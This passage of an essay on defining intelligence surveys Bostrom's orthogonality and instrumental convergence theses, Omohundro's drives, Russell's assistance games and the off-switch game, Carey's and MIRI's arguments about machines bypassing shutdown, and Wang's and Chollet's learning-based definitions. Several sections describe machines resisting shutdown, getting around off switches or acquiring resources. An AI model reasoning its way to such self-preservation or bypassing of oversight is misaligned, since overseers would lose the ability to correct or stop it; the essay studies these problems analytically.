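Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality in the fuller sense that some philosophers use. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares normally about his future pains and pleasures, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday, even though he suffers as much as anyone would when Tuesday comes. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be excellent at planning, including at scheduling his operations for Tuesdays.

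If intelligence is only skill at finding means, there is little reason to expect it to rule out particular ends. This makes the thesis easier to defend, though partly by definition. Bostrom allows that there may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, but replies that an agent could lack the faculty needed for that understanding and still plan superbly. The substantive claim is that planning far above the human level doesn't require such a faculty, which some philosophers deny. Bostrom uses the narrow concept for a practical reason, which is that predicting what a powerful system will do requires knowing what it can bring about, whether or not we would call it rational.

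The thesis also covers only what is possible. It doesn't imply that any particular goal is likely, or that engineers could easily give a machine the goal they want. But Bostrom thinks a goal such as calculating digits of pi would probably be easier to build in than human values.

### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom suggests several ways to predict the behaviour of a superintelligent machine, even if it could have almost any final goal. If we know what goal its designers meant to give it, and trust that they succeeded, we can expect it to pursue that goal. If the machine began as a detailed copy of a human brain, it might inherit that person's motives. Or we could look for things that would be useful for almost any goal. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that such things exist and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them.

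Self-preservation is one instrumental goal, because an agent with a goal that extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists. Bostrom thinks that keeping the same final goal is in a sense even more fundamental, because a program that can copy itself or move to another computer doesn't need any particular body to survive, as long as something continues to pursue its goal. People tend to see survival as more important because most of us also value it for its own sake.

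An agent might still change its final goal. If potential partners can inspect its goals, it might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that they will trust it. If other agents care what its goals are, it might have a reason to change them to suit those agents. It might also want to become a certain kind of agent, such as a compassionate one, or drop a rarely used part of its utility function to save storage. Similarly, someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have a child, knowing that they will come to love that child for its own sake.

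Better technology and more resources are also useful for most goals. Even a machine with no rivals and a modest goal could keep acquiring them. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips, and which has made them. Suppose it assigns a 99.9% probability to having counted correctly. Another round of checking might raise this to 99.99%, which is worth doing if the machine has no better use for its resources. Each further check would add less, but as long as checking had no downside, the machine would go on checking and acquiring the equipment to do so. Similarly, a machine whose goal concerns only its home planet could use resources from distant stars to build defences or to calculate how to run the planet better.

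The paperclip example assumes that the machine loses no utility by checking. If its utility function included even a small penalty for each unit of material it used, it would eventually stop. Bostrom also lists conditions under which expansion wouldn't be worthwhile. An agent might lack efficient technology for reaching new resources, or find that equally powerful rivals already hold them. He admits that the reasoning becomes complicated, in ways we do not fully understand, when an agent can't rule out the existence of other superintelligent agents.

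Convergence makes an agent's intermediate aims easier to predict than its actions. A superintelligent machine seeking more energy might get it by a method nobody had thought of. Bostrom worries most about machines that behave well only as a means to another goal. A machine whose goal is to compute digits of pi will cooperate with people as long as that yields the most digits. If its situation changed so that destroying people would yield more, its behaviour would change at once, even though its goal had not.

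### Where Omohundro and Bostrom differ

The two accounts are so similar that the mathematician Olle Häggström treats them as a single theory in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018). Bostrom credits Omohundro with two pioneering papers and says the underlying idea is the same. But Omohundro and Bostrom disagree about how rational an intelligent machine has to be.

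A smaller disagreement is over the word "drive". Bostrom likes its brevity but thinks it suggests a psychological urge that a person feels and may resist by willpower. Filling out a tax return is useful for many human goals, since it prevents trouble with the authorities, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it. The chess robot's resistance to shutdown is likewise a step in a plan, and it disappears if the step is no longer needed. Omohundro's explanation is much the same, since he describes the drives as economic, but his language sometimes suggests a felt urge, as when he says that systems will always "feel the pressure" to get more resources.

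Bostrom also says that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational, even instrumentally, in every domain. He doesn't expect intelligent agents to remove all their inconsistencies. An agent whose beliefs break the laws of probability can lose money to a clever bookmaker. But if it doesn't expect to meet one, or has a policy of not betting, leaving its beliefs as they are does little harm and saves effort.

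The agent that gives each of two horses a 60% chance loses 20 cents whenever a bookmaker sells it both tickets. If that happens in one race out of every 1,000, the inconsistency costs it an average of 0.02 cents a race. A repair that costs more than it saves isn't worth making. Omohundro's proviso about expense allows for such cases, so he and Bostrom disagree about how often they arise. Omohundro expects a self-improving machine to find most repairs worthwhile, since the expense comes once and the benefit lasts for the rest of the machine's existence. Bostrom sees no strong general reason to expect this.

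Bostrom's point is more convincing for beliefs than for preferences. An inconsistent belief may do no harm until somebody offers a bet on it, but an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis wastes fuel driving between them even if nobody offers it a bet. An agent without a car would not make these trips, so it could leave the inconsistency uncorrected.

They differ in a similar way about self-improvement. Omohundro describes it as almost a force of nature and expects machines to work around any barrier to it. Bostrom agrees that greater intelligence would help with many goals, but says its value depends on the agent's situation. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. Bostrom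 makes an exception for an agent with nearly unlimited goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence. It would value intelligence very highly, because more intelligence could give it control of the future.

Bostrom's warning therefore doesn't depend on the exploitation argument. A machine with some inconsistent beliefs could still predict that it will make no more paperclips after shutdown. Omohundro accepts something similar, saying that even simple insects, which only respond to stimuli, protect themselves from predators. So machines could have the drives he describes even if he is wrong that self-improving systems approach perfect rationality. But then he would have less reason to expect every powerful machine to have a single, stable utility function to protect.

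Omohundro and Bostrom agree on orthogonality. Omohundro said in 2008 that his argument applied whatever a system's goal was. The slides for his later talk, *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, explicitly state that a system's intelligence and its goals are orthogonal. They also list kinds of harmful utility function, from sloppy ones, where the designer meant well, to sadistic ones, which reward a machine for frustrating other agents' goals. A highly intelligent machine could have any of these utility functions.

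Omohundro thinks that designers must give machines altruistic values from the beginning, because a rational machine would resist having them added later. He proposes starting with deliberately limited machines, which would use only a fixed pool of resources and place a high value on shutting down in specified circumstances. People could then use these machines to help design less limited ones. But a limited machine would still have a fixed objective, and it would shut down only in the circumstances its designers had thought to specify.

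## Machines that do not know their objective

Russell would give up the fixed objective, which even Omohundro's limited machines would have. He wants machines whose only purpose is to satisfy human preferences and which start out uncertain what those preferences are. Such a machine would have a reason to ask questions, accept correction and let people switch it off. Critics doubt that this deference would survive programming errors or continue once the machine had learned a lot. Some also doubt that people have the kind of preferences the theory assumes.

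### Why Russell calls the standard model a mistake

Russell thinks it was a mistake to carry the original definition of intelligence over from people to machines. He calls it "perfectly reasonable" for people, who have objectives of their own. A machine has only the objectives people give it, so its success benefits them only if those objectives cover everything people care about, with the right trade-offs.

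Writing down a complete objective is easy in chess, where the rules define winning, but much harder outside games. Someone who sends a robot to fetch coffee also cares about how much it spends, whether it knocks anyone over, and many other things that nobody would think to list. Russell compares the problem to stories about genies, in which the third wish is always to undo the first two. A capable machine with a fixed objective might prevent people from undoing what it has done, since that would defeat its objective.

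More intelligence can make a bad objective more harmful. Another of Russell's examples is a social media algorithm designed to maximise clicks. A weak algorithm finds posts that its users already like, while a stronger one could learn to change the users so that their clicks become easier to predict.

Russell's alternative is for machines to pursue our objectives. *Human Compatible* gives three principles for building such machines. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour, including commands, requests, inaction and the things people have built. Russell defines preferences broadly, as rankings of lotteries over complete futures, so they cover anything a person might care about.

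He describes this as a move from a "unary" to a "binary" notion. One can judge how well a chess program plays without knowing anything about its owner, but under the new model one has to look at both the machine and the people it serves. The standard model still applies as a special case, for tasks where people can specify the whole objective.

### When uncertainty makes a difference

Uncertainty about an objective doesn't always change what a machine does. Suppose a gardening robot assigns a 70% probability to its owner wanting flowers and 30% to vegetables. A bed of the right kind is worth 10, the wrong kind 0, and a mixed bed 6 either way. On average, flowers are worth 7, vegetables 3 and a mixed bed 6, so the robot plants flowers. A robot with no uncertainty and a fixed utility function that gave the beds those same values would also plant flowers.

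Now suppose the robot can ask the owner, which subtracts 1 for the trouble. It would then plant the right bed, for a total of 10 − 1 = 9. The robot with fixed values has no reason to ask, because no answer could change those values, and asking would lower its total from 7 to 6. Averaging the possible objectives into one is therefore valid only if the robot cannot get more evidence about the true objective.

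Russell finds it odd that researchers overlooked uncertainty about the objective for so long. In the 1980s they accepted that machines would be uncertain about the world and the effects of actions, but they still assumed that machines would know the objective perfectly. A program that recommends medical treatments, for example, can't know in advance how each patient weighs a longer life against side effects. In Russell's model, the machine keeps receiving such information while it runs.

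### Assistance games

The formal version of Russell's proposal is the assistance game, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a machine act in the same environment to serve the person's objective, which only the person knows. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this game.

1. Chance determines the starting state s and a parameter θ, which encodes the person's objective. The person knows θ, and the machine knows only how probable each θ is.
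2. The person and the machine each choose an action. The person's choice can depend on θ, but the machine's can depend only on the states and actions so far.
3. The pair earns a shared reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H is the person's action and a_R is the machine's.
4. The environment moves to a new state, and the next round begins.

The aim is to maximize the expected total of discounted rewards. To do its part, the machine needs a model of how people with different objectives behave. Suppose 60% of owners who want vegetables put up a rabbit fence, but only 10% of those who want flowers do. If the gardening robot sees its owner putting up a fence, the probability that the owner wants vegetables rises from 30% to 0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 72%. The robot should now plant vegetables, although nobody has told it to.

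In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a machine works out a person's objective by watching the person act alone. In an assistance game, the person can also choose actions to inform the machine, and the machine can take this into account. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how much this can matter.

In one example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants A, but the robot gives A a probability of 20% and B a probability of 80%. The person puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes people act as if they were alone expects someone who wanted A to do this always, and someone who wanted B to do it half the time. The probability of A therefore rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3. The robot still gives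 B the higher probability, so it puts its block on top and builds the wrong shape. The person couldn't have avoided this by starting on top, because that would have ruled out A immediately.

A robot that expects people to be informative, by contrast, reasons that someone who wanted B would have put the first block on top, since that leaves no doubt. It therefore takes a block at the side to mean A and completes the right shape, however improbable it thought A was at first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy in games where each objective has its own signal and the person loses nothing by signalling. The proof assumes that people choose almost perfectly, and many real tasks have no such signals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms by which the person and the assistant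 can both learn nearly optimal policies when they interact repeatedly.

### The off-switch game

Omohundro's chess robot resists shutdown because it can't win games when it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to study whether uncertainty about the objective removes this incentive. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once without consulting the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by telling the person its plan and letting them allow the action or switch the robot off.

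Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4. The person knows which value is correct, but the robot doesn't.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person allows the action only when it is good.

The robot does best by leaving the off switch alone, even though it is not programmed to obey and its best guess is that the action is good. If the person switches it off, that is evidence that the action would have done harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a person who always chooses correctly, and that it strictly gains if it is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

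But people make mistakes. Suppose the person chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 12 × e = 6 − 10.8e. This is better than acting at once only if e is below 4.8/10.8, or about 0.44. If the person chose by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth 0.6, half the value of acting, because the choice would carry no information about whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

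The robot also has less reason to defer as it becomes more certain. The table keeps the payoffs fixed and varies only the probability that the action is good.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a person who never errs | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2 | 6 | 44% |
| 90% | 7.8 | 9 | 12% |
| 99% | 9.78 | 9.9 | 1.2% |
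| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain gains nothing by deferring, and the slightest chance of human error is a reason to bypass the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for the case where the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the better of the other two options is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

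π′ measures how much more willing the person becomes to allow the action as its value rises, and E[π′] is the average of π′. Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to defer when it is uncertain about the action's value and the person is responsive to that value, and less reason when it strongly expects the action to be good or bad.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, so a designer can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to defer but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

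### Mistakes in the machine's own model

The theorems assume that the machine starts with sound beliefs about the person's objective. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a machine that can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which it is and can advise the machine. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that causes the machine to value the bad outcome at +54. The faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the person advises, since it values that action at either 2 or 54. The person therefore loses 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. The person can gain at most 2 in the other cases, so they would be better off without the machine.

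An off switch that the machine can ignore doesn't help, because the faulty machine is certain that the action is good, which puts it in the last row of the table. Carey found that a hard-wired switch did help. The person could recommend the safe action and switch the machine off if it did anything else, which gave an expected value of 0.9. But if the machine could get around the switch, the faulty version would do so, and the expected value became negative again.

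Carey also considered rewarding the machine for shutting down. With a large reward, it shut down even when it was working properly. With a reward equal to what it would otherwise have expected to gain, the scheme worked if bypassing the switch left the machine slightly worse off, but failed if it left the machine slightly better off.

This objection is serious because people need an off switch most when something else has gone wrong. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot can recover from a poor starting belief, but only if it assigns the truth some probability. Carey's faulty machine assigns it none, so no evidence can correct the error. *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which a machine in an assistance game will shut down when a vigilant person would ask it to. One condition is that the machine knows everything the person has observed. This is demanding, since people often want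 to stop a machine because they have noticed something it missed.

Carey instead proposes making shutdown depend on one small, carefully checked component, so that a mistake elsewhere in the machine's beliefs can't disable it. His detour example shows that this isn't enough if the rest of the machine has a reason to avoid the component.

### When the machine has learned enough

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised another limitation. In their game, the off switch is the robot's only source of information about the objective. A robot with another source might disable the switch, find out whether the action was good, and then decide for itself.

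In the numerical example, a robot that could reliably learn the answer by itself would have an expected value of 6, the same as from deferring to a perfect person. If the person errs 5% of the time, deferring has an expected value of only 6 − 10.8 × 0.05 = 5.46, so the robot does better by keeping control. This does little harm if the robot has learned the right objective, because the person still gets what they want, but it is dangerous if the robot has learned the wrong one.

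Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Problem of Fully Updated Deference* that if a machine's rule for turning evidence about people into an objective is slightly wrong, it will end up with the wrong objective even after seeing all the evidence. The machine would then have nothing more to learn from people and no reason to defer to them. A machine that could foresee this would also have a reason to avoid shutdown now, so that it could pursue the objective later.

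A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), illustrates the argument with a machine that considers three things people might want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch. The machine calculates that letting the programmer press it would be better than guessing, because people will probably pursue their true objective more effectively than it would. But it calculates that staying on and asking people their favourite colour would be better still. They tell it red, and it fills the universe with red paperclips, although what people actually wanted was not among the three possibilities.

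"Problem of Fully Updated Deference" explains why preventing the machine from learning too much fails to preserve its deference. If human behaviour reveals nothing about the true objective, the machine has no reason to believe that people would serve that objective better than it would. And if nothing else can settle what the objective is, the machine can average the objectives it still considers possible into a fixed one, as the gardening robot did when it couldn't ask.

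In reply to the blog post, Russell argued that designing a machine to search for human values is real progress, even if the search rule might be wrong. He compared the problem to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing a correct algorithm is much easier than guessing the answer. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly simpler than a full description of them, but objected that nobody knows a correct rule and that an incorrect one gives no protection. Russell also maintained, for the reasons in the original paper, that the machine would let itself be switched off, because it would start with weak beliefs and become more certain only gradually.

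Another defence, *Updated Deference Is Not a Strong Argument against the Utility Uncertainty Approach*, disputes the argument's main worked example but allows that the approach may have other fatal problems. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, explained the disagreement in a comment on that post. Uncertainty doesn't keep a machine correctable once it has all the evidence, so designers still need a learning rule that eventually gives the right answer. Many researchers think such a rule is very hard to find, and wanted correctable machines so that they wouldn't need one.

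Yudkowsky's and Carey's arguments are closely related. Uncertainty protects people against mistakes that the machine's model allows for, but not against mistakes in the model itself. Gradual learning helps in practice because people have time to notice that something is wrong, but they would have less time if the machine learned quickly.

### Whether people have the right kind of preferences

An assistance game also assumes that there is a θ to find, and Russell acknowledges several difficulties with finding it. People's actions don't always reflect what they want. A machine that assumed people were perfectly rational would conclude that someone who blundered in a game of chess had wanted to lose. Preferences also change, so a machine serving someone for years has to decide whether to satisfy the preferences they have today or those they will have later. It might steer people towards preferences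 that are easier to satisfy, as the social media algorithm does. Most actions also affect more than one person, so the machine needs some way to weigh different people's preferences against each other.

Other critics think preferences are the wrong target altogether. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences don't capture the values and reasons behind them, and that people may hold values that no single scale can compare. They would have an AI system follow norms that suit its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected could agree on. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a similar argument from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values have no common measure. If Berlin was right, there is no true utility function for the machine to discover. An assistance game normally includes uncertainty about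 which utility function a person has, but not about whether they have one at all.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves a result that makes this objection more concrete. Developers often train language models by showing people two answers and asking which is better. Someone who finds the answers impossible to compare still has to choose, and may choose differently next time, which the machine will interpret as a mistake. A machine that overestimates how often people err has less reason to defer to them about the off switch. The robot in the first row of the table would stop deferring if it took a person's random choices between incomparable options as a sign that they were wrong half the time.

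Benavoli and colleagues would let people report that they can't compare two options, which means giving up von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness axiom. For shutdown, they would also give up the continuity axiom. Their machine puts obeying a shutdown instruction strictly ahead of its task, so no amount of success at the task can make up for disobeying. Designers impose this rule, and it would hold even if the machine were certain about everything else. It therefore avoids the problem in the last row of the table, though the designers still have to get the machine to learn or follow the rule correctly.

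I find none of these objections decisive against using assistance games for limited tasks.

### Experiments

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in tiny environments with about ten possible objectives. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger game in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, following a plan that the assistant can't see. There are more than 10^400 possible plans. Placing or removing a block correctly earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1 point.

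A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, and separates guessing the plan from acting on the guess. A neural network estimates which type of block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses these estimates to choose the assistant's action.

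Training took far more games than people could play, so the assistant practised with a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulations. The ones that acted almost perfectly rationally predicted real players poorly and produced the worst assistants, which supports Russell's warning about assuming that people act rationally. The researchers chose a simulation that combined planning with imitation of five real players.

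| Assistant | Building actions by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate an expert human assistant | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Sixteen people then each built a house alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitation-trained assistant and with an expert human assistant, in random order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. When a player removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the rest.

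These results show that assistance games can work with an enormous number of possible objectives. They don't address the objections, because the problems those objections describe couldn't arise in this game. The assistant's hypotheses covered every arrangement of blocks, so they always included the correct plan. The players also worked from a fixed plan, so they had no incomparable values or changing preferences.

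Yudkowsky objected that nobody knows how to give a modern neural network uncertainty about a chosen objective. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by putting the uncertainty in a procedure that runs a language model. The paper's system, REVOIR, has the model list possible meanings of a user's request and score how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and asks one only if the expected improvement is worth the user's trouble, the same calculation the gardening robot made when it decided whether to ask about flowers.

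In simulated cooking tasks, REVOIR had to satisfy users' hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. With examples of other users to learn from, it satisfied 59% of preferences for users like those in the examples and 56% for new ones. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than a system that always asked, so asking more questions wasn't enough to make an assistant helpful.

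In a second test, on ambiguous factual questions, some users could correct a wrong answer afterwards. With a small language model, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could make corrections. Ordinary reasoning models asked very few questions when set to reason for longer. Language models simulated the users in both tests. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it might miss a question that is useful only as preparation for another. Zhi-Xuan co-wrote the paper, which suggests that one can reject preferences as the ultimate target and still find assistance games useful for working out what someone means.

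### A new definition or a new use?

Russell says the problem of control requires "a change in the definition of AI itself". The definition of AI as a field does have to change if the field's purpose is to build machines that benefit people, but it is less clear that the definition of intelligence does.

A machine in an assistance game still chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Its ultimate objective is also fixed, in a sense, because it always aims to satisfy the person's preferences, whatever they turn out to be. The new uncertainty is about a fact, the value of θ. Once we fix a model of how the person behaves, the game becomes a problem for a single agent that can't observe everything, a kind of problem researchers had studied for decades. AssistanceZero needed the same prediction and planning abilities as the chess program it came from.

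Russell's proposal changes how to judge a machine. Suppose two household robots are equally good at predicting and planning, but one follows a fixed list of chores and the other learns what its owner wants. If the owner's baby falls asleep, the first may go on vacuuming, while the second may notice the owner tiptoeing and stop. The second serves its owner better, although the first could be just as intelligent by the original definition. An owner who gave few clues about what they wanted would get less from the second robot, even if it reasoned just as well.

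Russell's binary notion describes a relationship between a machine and the people it serves, and how well that relationship goes depends only partly on the machine's intelligence. A very intelligent machine could fail his test by pursuing the wrong objective, and a simple one could pass it in a narrow job. This fits Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

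## Intelligence as learning and adaptation

Russell changed whose objectives a machine should serve, but he still judged intelligence by how well an agent achieves objectives. Pei Wang and François Chollet think this measures the wrong thing. A program can achieve its objective perfectly because a programmer worked out every answer beforehand, in which case the intelligence was the programmer's. Wang and Chollet instead judge a system by how well it handles problems that nobody has solved for it.

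### Wang: too little knowledge and too few resources

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) argues that a working definition should be close to common usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be as simple as possible. He then defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources".

- Adaptation: the system changes how it handles problems in light of its experience, so it may solve the same problem differently next month.
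- Insufficient knowledge: the system doesn't know enough to guarantee a right answer, and it may meet problems that its designer never foresaw.
- Insufficient resources: memory and processing power are finite and problems arrive at any time, so the system can't consult everything it knows before it has to act.

Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) keeps knowledge open to revision by attaching two numbers to each belief. One is the share of the evidence that supports the belief, and the other is a confidence, normally n/(n + 1), where n is the amount of evidence. After one white swan, the belief that swans are white has a support of 1 and a confidence of 1/2. After ten swans, nine of them white, the support is 0.9 and the confidence about 0.91. The confidence never reaches 1, so later experience can always change the belief.

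A noughts and crosses program that stores the right reply to every position never loses. By Wang's definition it has no intelligence, because it already has all the knowledge it will need, finds each reply immediately, and does not change its behaviour with experience. A child who loses most games but stops falling for the same trap does have some. AIXI, the agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale, also fails Wang's test. It learns superbly but needs unlimited computation.

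Wang's boundary fits common usage fairly well, since few people would call a pocket calculator intelligent. It fits less well for a program that learns chess by playing and whose owner then switches off its learning. The program would stop being intelligent, although it would play every position as before. Wang could reply that the program has only kept a skill it acquired while it was intelligent.

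Wang's online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*, still defines intelligence in terms of goals, as the ability of an information system "to achieve its goals with insufficient knowledge and resources". He therefore disagrees with Russell about the conditions under which achieving goals counts as intelligence. Bounded optimality also takes limited resources into account, but it allows a designer to find the best program in advance and install it, whereas Wang requires the system itself to cope with its limited knowledge and resources.

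### The exchange of 2020

In 2020 the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published a set of commentaries on Wang's article, along with his reply. Several commentators thought his definition excluded too much. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, praised the article but wanted a wider definition. Crosby and Shevlin (2020) accepted much of Wang's account but suggested that success at tasks should play a slightly larger role.

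Richard Sutton, who proposed the reward hypothesis, defended McCarthy's view that intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Under that view, it can be hard to tell when something has a goal. In *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (2020), Sutton answered that it depends on the observer. Someone who lives with a thermostat finds it useful to think of it as trying to keep the room at 20 degrees, while someone repairing it needs to think about switches and wires rather than a goal. Sutton therefore counts a system as achieving goals if we understand it better through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. He credited the idea to the philosopher Daniel Dennett in an earlier post, *The Definition of Intelligence* (2016).

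On this view, the chess program stays intelligent after its learning is switched off, because the best way to predict its moves is still to assume that it will try to win. But the view also implies that the same object can have a goal for one person and none for another. Anyone who wants a sharp boundary, as Wang does, will find this hard to accept, though it matters less to someone who thinks, as McCarthy did, that intelligence comes in kinds and degrees.

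Shane Legg also commented. His disagreement with Wang goes back to the measure he had built with Hutter, in which the ideal agent has unlimited computation. The usual defence of such ideals is that scientists should solve a simplified problem first and add the complications later. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang replies that this works only if the complications are separate problems. He thinks uncertain knowledge, limited time and limited memory are aspects of a single problem. For example, a learner with unlimited memory never has to decide what to forget, so a theory of such a learner doesn't help explain forgetting.

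The results so far support Wang less clearly than his argument suggests. MC-AIXI, a practical program derived from an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, scored highest on Legg and Veness's test. But its designers had to add methods for rationing computation that the ideal agent lacks, roughly as Wang would have predicted.

### Chollet: the efficiency of acquiring skill

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, shares Wang's interest in learning but wanted a quantity for comparing systems. In a talk quoted in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, he distinguishes intelligence, "which is a process", from skill, which is its output. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill across a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how hard it was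 to generalise from that experience.

The formula, in slightly simplified notation, is

I = Avg_T [ ω_T × θ_T × Σ_C p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

- T is a task, and the average covers every task in the chosen range.
- θ_T is the level of skill that counts as success, and ω_T is a weight for how much the task matters.
- C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training that brings the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability.
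- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system holds before training.
- E stands for experience, the useful information that training offers and the system doesn't yet have, again as a share of the solution.
- GD is generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that is still missing if one has only the system's initial state and the shortest program that does best on the training cases.

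Chollet measures a solution by the length of the shortest program that reaches the required skill. As with Legg and Hutter's formula, the result therefore can't be computed exactly and depends on the reference machine. Someone must also choose the tasks and their weights. Chollet discusses efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk as further things to measure, but his formula covers only efficiency in using information.

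### Ten examples or ten million

Suppose two systems reach 90% on a task, one after ten examples and the other after ten million. The shortest program that reaches 90% is 1,000 bits long, and each system starts with 100 of those bits, so P is 0.1 for both. For simplicity, the task has a weight of 1 and each system has only one possible curriculum.

The fast learner gets 20 useful new bits from each of its ten examples, or 200 bits in all, so E is 0.2. Even the best program for those examples would still lack 600 bits of the solution, so GD is 0.6. The task contributes 0.9 × 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 1.8 to the fast learner's score.

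The slow learner retains so little that later examples keep giving it information it has already seen and lost. If each example provides a thousandth of a bit on average, ten million examples provide 10,000 bits, and E is 10. The examples also cover nearly every situation that could arise, so GD is only 0.05. The contribution is 0.9 × 0.05 / (0.1 + 10), or about 0.0045, some 400 times smaller.

A third system needs no examples, because its programmer wrote the whole solution into it. Here P is 1, and both E and GD are 0, so the contribution is 0. The table compares these scores with a measure of lifetime reward that gives one point for each correct answer. The comparison assumes that a learner is right half the time until its training is complete.

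| System | Points over 1,000 questions | Points over 20 million questions | Contribution in Chollet's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from ten examples | 896 | 17,999,996 | 1.8 |
| Learns from ten million examples | 500 | 14,000,000 | 0.0045 |
| Has the solution built in | 900 | 18,000,000 | 0 |

Lifetime reward, like Chollet's formula, ranks the fast learner above the slow one, so measures of achievement can reflect learning. But lifetime reward ranks the built-in solution first, while Chollet's formula ranks it last. The two measures also differ in how long they penalize a slow start. Over ten billion questions, the slow learner would earn within 0.05% of the fast learner's reward, but its score under Chollet's formula would stay the same.

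The difference is smaller for a measure that covers many environments, such as Legg and Hutter's. A programmer can hard-code the solution to one task but not to every task a computer could simulate, so a high score requires learning unless the system has an astronomically large table of answers. Chollet's approach matters most when the list of tasks is short and known in advance, as in most tests researchers give machines.

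Built-in skill may still deserve some credit. A doctor who makes a difficult diagnosis is using knowledge acquired years ago, and using it well seems to take intelligence even if the doctor learns nothing from the case. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* accepts that efficiency in acquiring skills is one sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it, which seems about right to me.

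### What the ARC-AGI tests measure

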